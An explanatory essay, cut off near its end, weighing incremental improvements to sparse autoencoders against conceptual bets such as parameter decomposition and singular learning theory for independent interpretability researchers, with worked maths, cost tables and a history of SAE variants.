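# Small tool improvements or conceptual bets: what independent interpretability researchers should work on

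## Sparse autoencoders, their scores, and what one person can afford

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network computes and how those computations produce its behaviour. Companies and universities do much of this work, but enough models and software are public for outsiders to take part. An independent researcher, meaning someone without a laboratory or university post, usually has a grant or fellowship lasting about six months and at most a few thousand dollars to rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks. That is enough for one serious project, perhaps two, so the choice matters a good deal.

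An independent researcher could do incremental tool-tuning, which means changing the architecture, loss function or training of an existing interpretability tool to raise its scores. Laboratories do this too. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes, Anthropic's interpretability team welcomed any change that consistently cut its tool's training loss by 1% or more. The researcher could instead make a conceptual bet by working on a new account of what networks represent or compute, with a low chance of success but a large payoff if the account is right.

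Some projects are both tool improvements and conceptual bets. The same notes propose that a feature inside a network has two sides, what it represents about the input and what it does to the output, and then turn that idea into two extra terms in an existing tool's loss. A brief trial gave results about as good as the ordinary method's, which was inconclusive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from many institutions, argues that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements. That is surely true of the field, but it doesn't help one person with six months choose which to attempt.

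The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the tool with the longest public record on this question, because people have funded, published and later audited small improvements to it. To follow the argument, readers need to know what an SAE does and how its makers score it.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much SAE research, the main list has 2,304 numbers. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and researchers call these numbers neurons.

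Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a sense of how common the problem is. GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a smaller language model. That is under 2%. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

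The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to draw on a page. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. (A feature here is roughly a property of the input, such as "this text is Korean".) Two numbers allow only two perpendicular directions, and when the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra features in directions that were not perpendicular.

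This arrangement causes interference between features. Suppose the network stores all five features as directions of length 1, evenly spaced around the plane, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully on, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even though the neighbour is absent. The network can remove this interference by subtracting a little from every reading and then applying a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. But if two features are on at once, their readings mix, so the scheme works well only when features seldom occur together. The trade-off is much better in a space of thousands of dimensions, which has an enormous number of almost-perpendicular directions.

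If large models do the same, each feature's direction runs across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many directions, which makes neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues ruled superposition out by forcing models to use only one neuron at a time, and the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for either of the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features. The team gave up on designing language models whose neurons each respond to one feature and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

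### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is a second, much simpler network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the basic form in two equations:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the list of activations, which has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_E and adds a bias b_E, which gives one number for each dictionary entry, or latent. A typical SAE has 16,000 latents or more. The ReLU sets every negative number to zero, and the result is h, which is mostly zeros after training. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by its direction, a column of W_D, then adds up the results and a second bias to get x̂, the reconstruction.

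Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this quantity as small as possible:

||x − x̂||² + λ||h||₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the active latents' strengths, multiplied by λ, a number that the researcher picks. If λ is 0.1, activating one more latent at strength 0.5 adds 0.05 to the second term, so the total loss falls only if the squared error drops by more than 0.05. A higher λ therefore gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

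The SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling every decoder column. The basic design prevents this by fixing the length of the columns. Anthropic's 2024 notes instead multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its column, which the team believed was the most important of its changes to training since *Towards Monosemanticity*. This is a typical example of tool-tuning because it adds one factor to one term of the loss. Other variants replace the ReLU, such as the TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents and discards the rest.

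The loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. Researchers hope they will be because of superposition. If activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, a dictionary that reconstructs them sparsely should contain those directions. In general, nobody can recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one, and only sparsity makes it possible here. After training, a researcher works out what a latent stands for by reading the passages on which it is most active and checking how changing its value affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues did this for a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion sets of activations and found many latents far easier to interpret than the neurons.

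### Two scores and a frontier

The two halves of the loss have matching scores. L0 is the average number of latents active at once, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive ability survives when a researcher replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction:

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Each H is the language model's loss at predicting the next token, where lower is better. H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H₀ the loss when the researcher sets the activations to zero, and H* the loss when the model runs on the reconstruction. If H_orig is 3.0, H₀ is 10 and H* is 3.2, the score is (3.2 − 10) / (3.0 − 10), or 6.8 / 7, about 0.97.

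That score is nearly perfect largely because the zeroed model is so bad. If H₀ had been 5, the same damage would have scored 0.90. A rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 is also not small for a language model, since it means the model assigns about 18% less probability to the correct next token, as a geometric average.

Neither score means much alone, since a researcher can improve one by making the other worse. Anthropic's notes describe several SAEs, trained on a one-layer model, that differ only in λ. At λ = 2, about 100 latents were active at once and the SAE recovered 98.3% of the loss. At λ = 5 the figures were 39 latents and 96.4%, and at λ = 10 they were 20 latents and 91.4%.

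Three invented SAEs show how these scores compare. Ash has an L0 of 40 and recovers 0.96 of the loss, Birch has an L0 of 80 and recovers 0.98, and Cedar has an L0 of 60 and recovers 0.95. Ash dominates Cedar because it uses fewer latents and reconstructs better, so by these scores there is no reason to use Cedar. Neither Ash nor Birch dominates the other, since Birch reconstructs better and Ash is sparser. Together they make up the Pareto frontier, the set of results that nobody can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. A new method that reached 0.97 at an L0 of 40 would dominate Ash and move the frontier. Most papers that propose a better SAE have claimed this kind of improvement.

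Even this comparison takes some care, since large swings in L0 can make a method seem to move the frontier. Anthropic's team saw cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% and cut L0 by 30%.

### Why the scores are proxies

Researchers can't check an SAE against known answers the way they can check an image classifier against labelled photographs. The language model's features formed during training, and the SAE is supposed to supply the list of them that such a check would need. It also isn't settled what would belong on that list. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and didn't commit to any. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a single number that would show whether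 an SAE was working, and reported finding nothing satisfactory.

Researchers estimate an SAE's usefulness with proxy metrics, which they can compute on the SAE itself. The most common is loss recovered at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out an extreme case in which this metric could fail. An SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could assign a separate latent to every list of activations it was given and reconstruct each one perfectly. Its scores would be unbeatable, but it would be a lookup table that explained nothing about the model.

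Real SAEs are nowhere near that extreme, but researchers dispute how far ordinary gains on the proxy metrics can be trusted. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) describes a field in which someone changes a penalty or an activation function, argues from the proxy metrics that the change helps, and others build on whichever variant scored best. Many small gains add up if the metrics rank SAEs correctly. Otherwise, people put their effort into changes that only look better and discard some that really were. The case for tool-tuning therefore depends on how accurately the metrics rank SAEs.

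Synthetic data is the one setting where the true features are known. A researcher can invent a dictionary of directions, generate artificial activations from it, train an SAE on them and measure how much of the dictionary the SAE recovers. Chanin used such a data set with 16,384 known features. This kind of data can expose a bad method or metric, but it resembles a language model's activations only as far as its designers guessed correctly what the model's features are like.

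### What training costs

Free software now handles most of the tasks that once required a laboratory's engineers. TransformerLens lets a researcher read and alter a language model's activations as the model runs. Decode Research's SAELens trains SAEs and can load existing ones in a few lines of code, including those in Gemma Scope, a large public set for Google's Gemma 2 models. SAELens works with or without TransformerLens, and its browser-based tutorials include one on artificial data. Another library, dictionary_learning, provides training code for many SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues used it to train more than 200 SAEs of seven types.

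Computing time is cheap at this scale. According to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, on 14 November 2026 an RTX 3090 (an older gaming card) typically rented for about 20 cents an hour, an RTX 5090 for 67 cents and an H100 (a data-centre chip) for $2.84. A full day therefore costs less than $5 on the RTX 3090 and about $68 on the H100.

Multiplying the GPU hours reported in published papers by November's prices gives a rough estimate of what various jobs would cost an individual. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) starts from someone else's finished SAE, replaces its ReLU with a flexible curve that has about twenty adjustable numbers, and then trains briefly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained thirty SAEs on each of three models. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines a theory of where SAEs fail with a remedy, so it is both a conceptual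 bet and a tool improvement. *C²R* (2026) adds a term to the loss to stop latents from splitting up or absorbing one another's concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), at the top of the cost range, studies transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input.

| Job | GPU time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | 30 minutes, RTX 3090 | $0.10 |
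| Upgrading a released Gemma-2-2B SAE, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | 22 minutes, RTX 5090 (up to 1.5 hours with calibration) | $0.25 to $1 |
| One SAE on 300 million tokens, Chanin | 3 hours, H100 | $9 |
| One SAE on 1.5 billion tokens, Chanin | 12 hours, H100 | $34 |
| Thirty SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 17 hours, two A800s | $16 |
| Thirty SAEs on the larger Gemma-2-9B, same paper | 60 hours, two A800s | $56 |
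| All SAE training for *C²R* | 300 hours, H800 (priced as an H100) | $850 |
| All reported experiments in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 1,000 to 1,200 hours, H200 | $4,600 to $5,500 |

Thirty SAEs cost $16 while a single one cost $9, probably because running the language model to produce activations costs more than training an SAE on them, and a researcher who trains many SAEs side by side pays for the activations only once. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* notes that producing activations is the larger cost in its own method. Researchers who tune tools have to compare variants of a design, so they can take full advantage of this saving.

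These dollar figures will change. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, close to the figure two weeks earlier, but the H200 at $6.88. At that H200 price, the transcoder study would cost more than $6,800. Supply can be a worse problem than price, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that in early 2026 on-demand rental capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. An individual whose project can run on a gaming card is less exposed to these problems than one whose project needs H200s.

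The two kinds of project therefore differ little in cost at the start. The toy networks behind the superposition hypothesis were small enough that Elhage and colleagues could share some of the experiments as a browser notebook, and a first attempt at a better SAE costs less than a lunch. The large bills come later, when someone improving a tool has to show that the new SAE is better. Chanin spent 500 to 650 H100-hours, roughly $1,400 to $1,800 at November's prices, on evaluating sixteen SAEs at successive stages of training.

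## The case for small improvements to shared tools

Interpretability researchers share a handful of tools, so improving one helps every project that uses it. Glen Taggart, then an independent researcher, made this argument in a proposal on Manifund, a website where people publicly fund small projects. He thought SAEs were probably not the final form of the technique, but that improving them faster would benefit the whole field. Neel Nanda, who funded the proposal and whose team at Google DeepMind also works on SAEs, wrote that good SAEs could make a lot of valuable work possible and that SAE training was still "very janky and pre-paradigmatic".

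Suppose a researcher spends a six-month grant developing a better training method that saves 200 users two days of work each. The total is 400 days, and a result that nobody else builds on would have to be very good to match that.

This work is also practical for one person. Researchers have agreed metrics for SAEs, so they can show that a change helped without first persuading anyone to accept a new theory. An SAE can train in a few hours, and Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to take only one or two more. Any one idea may still fail, but the researcher loses about a day rather than half a year. Taggart planned to make trials quicker still by first building software with interchangeable activation functions, penalties and other parts, so that even unlikely ideas would be worth testing.

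Clear scores also make it easier to put a favourite idea aside. Taggart found ProLU, the design he was best known for, less interesting than some of his other ideas, but he put it first because it performed better. Nanda counted this in Taggart's favour.

A beginner who trains a few dozen SAEs learns to run careful experiments on a language model and produces a graph that a future employer can read in a minute. Three of the contributions below (ProLU, a design called BatchTopK, and an early account of a flaw called shrinkage) came from people who had taken part in MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.

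### Shrinkage, worked through

Shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty, the λ||h||₁ term in the basic SAE's loss. Take a single feature whose true strength is x, and let h be the value of its latent. If the feature doesn't overlap with any others and its decoder column has length 1, the loss is:

(x − h)² + λ|h|

For positive h, the slope of this function is −2(x − h) + λ. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives:

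h = x − λ/2

If x is smaller than λ/2 the formula gives a negative number, and the best available value is h = 0.

At λ = 0.4, a true value of 2 becomes 1.8, 0.5 becomes 0.3, and 0.15 becomes 0. Every feature that stays above zero loses 0.2, which is 10% of a value of 2 but 40% of a value of 0.5, so multiplying the whole reconstruction by a constant cannot correct the error. The SAE's penalty is necessary to keep most latents off, but it also lowers the latents that should be on.

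Statisticians have known about this shrinkage for decades. The first "s" in Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty, stands for it. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derived the effect for SAEs and measured it in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In five of the model's six layers, the SAE's reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations.

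Their repair needed little compute. They took finished SAEs, gave each latent its own multiplier, froze the encoder and retrained the decoder without the penalty. The squared error fell by 9%, and the increase in the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) caused by the SAEs fell by 24%. They had to freeze the encoder because many more latents switched on whenever they let it train.

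Another forum post, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, applied the penalty to the square root of each latent's value instead of the value itself. The square root grows slowly, so the penalty is relatively smaller for strong features. In the one-feature example, a true value of 2 becomes about 1.93 instead of 1.8.

### Separating whether a latent is on from how strong it is

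A more thorough fix is to stop using one number for two jobs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each latent two readings, one to determine whether it is on and another to set its size:

h = step(W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate) ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

Here x is again the whole list of activations and b_dec is the decoder's bias. The step function is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate readings, which are the numbers inside the step function.

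The penalty might still lower the gate readings for the features of strength 2 and 0.5 to 1.8 and 0.3. That no longer matters, because the gate opens for any reading above zero. If the two sets of weights are the same and b_mag is 0.2 higher than b_gate, the size readings are exactly 2 and 0.5.

The step function creates a difficulty in training. A slight change to a gate reading almost never flips the step from 0 to 1, so the reconstruction error gives the optimiser no hint about which way to move the gate. The team therefore added a third term to the loss. Writing g for the gate readings with negative values set to zero, the full loss is:

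||x − x̂(h)||² + λ||g||₁ + ||x − x̂_frozen(g)||²

The last term trains the gate readings to reconstruct the activations by themselves. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate readings don't distort the real decoder. Two full encoders would make the SAE much larger, so W_mag is a copy of W_gate with each latent's weights rescaled. The design therefore adds only two numbers per latent.

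In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs often needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to recover the same loss. The third term means each training step takes up to 50% more compute, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. People also rated 342 latents, in most cases without knowing which design the latent came from. They scored the Gated ones 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

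Taggart (2024), in *ProLU*, reached a similar design by a different route, and his work closely duplicated the DeepMind team's. His change fits in one line:

ProLU(m, b) = m if m > 0 and m + b > 0, otherwise 0

Here m is a latent's reading before the bias b is applied. An ordinary encoder computes ReLU(m + b) instead. If b is −0.5, the ordinary encoder turns readings of 1 and 2 into 0.5 and 1.5, so a feature that doubles in strength appears to triple. ProLU uses the bias only as a threshold, so it leaves those readings at 1 and 2 but still sets a reading of 0.3 to zero.

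ProLU has the same training difficulty as the gate, because a small change in b usually has no effect. Taggart devised two substitute gradients for b and compared the resulting SAEs with ordinary SAEs and with SAEs trained using the square-root penalty. He did 108 training runs on one layer of GPT-2, each on about 400 million tokens. ProLU improved the frontier over both baselines, though he gave no single figure like the DeepMind team's "half". ProLU with an L1 penalty did best at an L0 below 25. His runs produced no SAEs of that kind above 25, where ProLU with the square-root penalty did best.

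The function was a decade old. David Krueger commented under Taggart's post that one of his own papers had introduced it, and Taggart agreed that his contribution was a separate threshold for each latent and a way to learn those thresholds.

Researchers in both projects also tested their explanations and found them incomplete. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues took a trained standard SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain. They concluded that the rest came from better encoder and decoder directions. Taggart suspected that his substitute gradients happened to push towards a low L0, which researchers want but can't optimise directly, and that the tidy scaling mattered less.

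That supports tool-tuning, since a good measurement can show that a change works before anyone knows why. It should also make a beginner cautious about derivations like the one above. That derivation pointed to a real flaw, but fixing the flaw alone would have brought only a fraction of the improvement.

### From TopK to BatchTopK

OpenAI researchers removed the L1 penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, revived TopK, which dates from 2013 and keeps only each token's k largest latents:

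h = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" replaces the L1 sparsity penalty with a TopK activation, which keeps only the k largest latents for each input. The loss is then the squared reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses L0, the number of active latents, directly instead of searching for a penalty coefficient λ that produces it. The paper uses this method to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. In its comparisons, TopK, Gated and ProLU SAEs all beat ReLU SAEs, and TopK did best overall.

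*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) keeps a penalty but bases it on the number of active latents instead of the sum of their strengths. Its JumpReLU function leaves a reading z unchanged if it is above a learned threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise. In the one-feature example, an active latent now adds 0.4 to the loss, whatever its strength. Dropping a feature of strength 2 would add 4 to the squared error, so the loss is lower if the SAE keeps the feature at its full value. Dropping a feature of strength 0.5 adds only 0.25, so the loss is lower without it. The penalty therefore no longer shrinks the features that are kept, but it can still remove weak ones.

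Thresholds are hard to train for the same reason as gates, but the DeepMind team found a principled way to train them. A small change in θ rarely affects any one token, but over millions of tokens a few readings are always close to the threshold, so the average loss shifts. The team estimated that shift from the readings in a narrow window around θ.

TopK uses exactly k latents on every token, however simple or complicated the token is, which Gao and colleagues listed among their limitations. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixed this by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens. Bussmann, the first author, was an independent researcher.

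Suppose a batch has two tokens and k is 2. The first token's readings are 5, 4 and 3, and the second's are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps two from each token, so it drops the 3 but keeps the 0.5. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings in the batch: 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the directions are perpendicular, this cuts the total squared error from 9.04 to 0.29 with the same number of active latents. Real gains are much smaller, but trained BatchTopK SAEs did have one active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's result doesn't depend on the rest of its batch.

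The table is a historical record of five designs that all first appeared within about eight months in 2024, and its last column is not a ranking of current methods.

| Design | Flaw addressed | Change made | Gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, April 2024 | The L1 penalty shrinks active latents | Separate readings for on/off and size, with the penalty on the first only | Often half the L0 of ReLU at equal loss recovered |
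| ProLU, April 2024 | The encoder's bias distorts sizes | The bias acts only as a threshold | Better frontier than ReLU on GPT-2, no single figure |
| TopK, June 2024 | The L1 penalty shrinks latents and needs tuning | Keep the k largest latents, no penalty | Better than ReLU and ProLU, about level with Gated on reconstruction |
| JumpReLU, July 2024 | L1 is a poor substitute for L0 | A learned threshold per latent, with a penalty on L0 | Better than Gated, equal to or slightly better than TopK, on Gemma 2 9B |
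| BatchTopK, December 2024 | TopK spends the same number of latents on every token | Share the budget across a batch | Better than TopK on two models, mixed against JumpReLU |

The largest gain came when researchers first moved away from plain ReLU with an L1 penalty. Later gains were modest, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues called their own JumpReLU "a mild improvement". BatchTopK reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the lowest L0. BatchTopK is still an encouraging example for someone choosing a project, because changing one operation fixed a weakness that a leading laboratory had published.

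### Newer variants and who uses the old ones

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the SAE fixed and adapted the language model to it by training a small set of extra weights on 15 million tokens. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model running on the SAE's reconstruction. However, the SAE now describes a slightly altered model.

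*Aligned Training* (2026) changes how SAEs train without adding settings to tune, and improved the frontier on two models at three dictionary sizes. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces BatchTopK's fixed total of active latents per batch with a function that sets the number according to the input. Some gains are now very small. In one comparison in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, at an L0 of about 75, the new design had a squared error of 1.96, against 1.98 for JumpReLU, and loss recovered was 97.0% for both. The clearer benefit was that the new design used nearly all of its latents, while JumpReLU used 88%.

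The argument that gains multiply depends less on these successors than on people who use a design for something else. BatchTopK has many such users. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of how long different features last as a model reads, uses it for every SAE. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to the internal memory of recurrent language models and describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the two stable options. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses BatchTopK on a non-language model and notes that BatchTopK has no L1 coefficient to tune. This convenience may have helped the design spread as much as its place on the frontier did.

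JumpReLU reached users through the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use it, so anyone who downloads them gets the improvement without having to know about it. Chen and colleagues ran many of their experiments on those SAEs.

But a small improvement benefits many users only if they adopt it. ProLU improved on what most people were using when Taggart began, but within three months there were better options, and a second-best tool has few users. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues left ProLU out of their comparison because Gao and colleagues had already shown that Gated and TopK SAEs reconstructed better. An estimate of a tuning project's value should therefore include the chance that people will adopt someone else's version instead.

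### What has to be true for this to work

The case assumes that the proxy metrics track usefulness, but the designers were not sure that they do. Gao and colleagues wrote that improving the sparsity-reconstruction frontier was not the end goal. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues said it was unclear how well even their interpretability ratings matched the qualities that make an SAE useful.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a roughly tenfold improvement on the proxy, reconstruction error, brought no visible improvement in finding the features. The experiment used a toy network that squeezes 32 known features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 13 had about a tenth of the reconstruction error of L1 SAEs with L0s of 11 and 15, but it recovered only 11% of the 22 features, while the L1 SAEs recovered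 23% and 15%. With three runs per setting, those percentages are too noisy to show that L1 was better, and results from a toy network this small can't establish anything about Gemma.

Karvonen and colleagues call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient", and one design they tested, the Matryoshka SAE, does slightly worse on it but better on several other tests. Researchers who tune tools don't have to keep using the same score. They can tune to a better metric if someone has built one that is practical to run on every variant.

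The case also assumes that gains from separate improvements combine. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites reported gains in sparsity of roughly twofold over the ReLU baseline for both Gated SAEs and end-to-end training, which scores an SAE by its effect on the model's output. Nobody has compared the two methods under matched conditions or tested them together. Combining them might give a fourfold gain, or still only a twofold one if both correct the same fault.

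The designs in the table look more like substitutes than improvements that can be combined. With its shared weights, a Gated SAE is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE with a different training loss, and ProLU applies the same kind of threshold, so using all three together would not add up their gains. *Aligned Training* provides some evidence that other improvements can be combined, since its change also improved TopK and BatchTopK SAEs in part of the range. Changes of that kind are a better target for a beginner who wants lasting gains, because they work with whichever activation function is in favour.

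Finally, SAEs have to be the right tool to improve. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) collects the main criticisms of SAEs, including that they misrepresent the model's real computations, do poorly on practical tasks, and vary a good deal with their random initialization. If researchers soon replace SAEs, improvements to them won't be useful for long. Taggart partly conceded this when he wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be the final version.

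Much of the work would carry over to a method that replaced the current one. Code that stores activations, trains many variants side by side and puts each reconstruction back into the model would be useful for almost any successor that breaks activations into parts. Researchers could also keep comparing methods at matched sparsity and equal compute. BatchTopK has moved to recurrent models and drug discovery, which shows that even a single operation can be useful beyond its first setting.

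The reply is much weaker if the successor doesn't decompose activations at all. A researcher would then lose most of the code and keep general experimental skills, which many other projects could have taught just as well. Researchers can reduce this risk by following Taggart's proposal to spend the first weeks on software for testing many ideas instead of committing to one variant.

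## The case for conceptual bets

SAEs themselves began as a conceptual bet. In 2022, nobody could have improved on the state of the art for SAEs on language models, because hardly anyone was training them. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding to decompose images in the 1990s, but researchers lacked a reason to expect it to work on a language model until Elhage and colleagues published their account of superposition.

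Dictionary learning could easily have failed. Anthropic's team had already tried to solve the same problem by designing models with single-feature neurons, and that bet failed. Dictionaries worked much better, and small grants supported some of the early work on them outside the laboratories. Gated, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs are all later improvements that depended on the original idea.

The success of superposition isn't enough to justify another conceptual bet, though. People remember it because it led to useful research, and nobody keeps a list of the theories of neural networks that didn't, so this one success is weak evidence of how often such bets succeed.

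### Better scores on a wrong picture

SAEs are based on the assumption that each feature is a single direction, which can be more or less active. Some researchers think that many features are instead feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in the space of activations. Time of day is a natural candidate for a circle, because 23:59 is next to 00:00.

Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE with four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active. An SAE with twelve latents, spaced around the circle like the numbers on a clock, can approximate every point with only one active. Its squared error is largest halfway between two latents, 15 degrees from each, where it is sin² 15°, or about 0.067. The largest squared error falls to about 0.017 with 24 latents and 0.004 with 48.

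Someone tuning this SAE would see the reconstruction error fall to about a quarter with every doubling of the dictionary, at a constant L0 of 1. This would look like steady progress, but the list of latents would never include a circle. The training loss is also lower for the longer list. With λ at 0.4, and ignoring shrinkage, the average loss is about 0.51 with four latents and about 0.42 with twelve, so a better optimiser would only find the less informative answer more reliably.

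Real models do contain such circles. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. But they found the circle by looking for clusters among SAE latents, so a tool built on a wrong assumption helped them discover that the assumption was wrong. Improving such a tool's scores can still lead to a discovery like this if a researcher looks at what the latents have in common, but better scores won't prompt anyone to look.

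### What the weights do, and how training chose them

An SAE describes a model's activations, not the weights that produce them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that this makes it hard to edit a model's weights without unexpected results, or to predict how the model will behave on inputs unlike those researchers have studied.

Parameter decomposition is a bet that researchers should take the weights apart instead. It writes them as a sum of components:

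W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components must add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. The versions based on ablation (removing a part to see what changes) test the second condition during training by removing the components that the network supposedly doesn't need for an input and penalising any change in its output.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the idea. Let its weights be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It equals the sum of two simpler matrices:

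P₁ has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5)

P₂ has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

On the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (3, 3). P₁ alone also gives (3, 3) and P₂ gives zero, so a researcher can delete P₂ without changing the output. On the input (1, −1), P₁ gives zero and can be deleted instead. The layer has two mechanisms, one that triples what the inputs share and one that passes on their difference. Every weight and both neurons take part in both mechanisms, so examining the neurons one at a time would not reveal them.

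*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that, in toy networks whose mechanisms are known, parameter decomposition can recover mechanisms that don't line up with neurons, attention heads or layers, that operate on features in superposition, or that have several dimensions. Earlier work also used it to find induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, in a transformer trained on an artificial version of that task. The newer paper notes in a footnote that applying the same test to other networks requires first accepting that they contain such mechanisms. Working on parameter decomposition is therefore a bet that they do, which good results on toy networks can't settle.

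Singular learning theory (SLT) addresses an even more basic question, why training arrives at one solution rather than another. Its central quantity, also written λ but unrelated to the SAE penalty, measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the acceptable error falls. For a network with a single weight w and error w², the error is below ε when |w| is less than ε^½, so λ is ½. If the error is w⁴, |w| must be less than ε^¼, so λ is ¼. A solution with a lower λ is flatter and has more good weights around it, and in this sense it is simpler.

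For Bayesian learning, in which the learner weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they fit the data, the theory says that the preferred solution approximately minimises

nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples and L the average loss. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 20, and a simpler one has a loss of 0.012 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples their totals are about 148 and 81, so the simpler solution wins. With 100,000 examples they are about 1,230 and 1,315, and the more accurate one wins. The theory therefore predicts abrupt changes in what a network has learned, and an SAE trained on a finished model has nothing to say about those. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues have used estimates of λ to divide the training of small transformers into stages.

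Real networks don't learn in quite the way singular learning theory (SLT) describes. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning …*, Dmitry Vaintrob likes the mathematics but argues that the finite size and very high dimension of real networks limit its practical use. Vaintrob thinks the good experiments in the area support a looser analogy between learning and thermodynamics more than they confirm SLT itself. If that's right, a newcomer could make useful measurements but couldn't claim that SLT explains them.

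### Circuits small enough to check

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's TopK paper, made the best-known recent case for ambitious work in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, citing a project on weight-sparse models as the main evidence. Researchers train these models from scratch with most weights fixed at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and its role is easier to trace.

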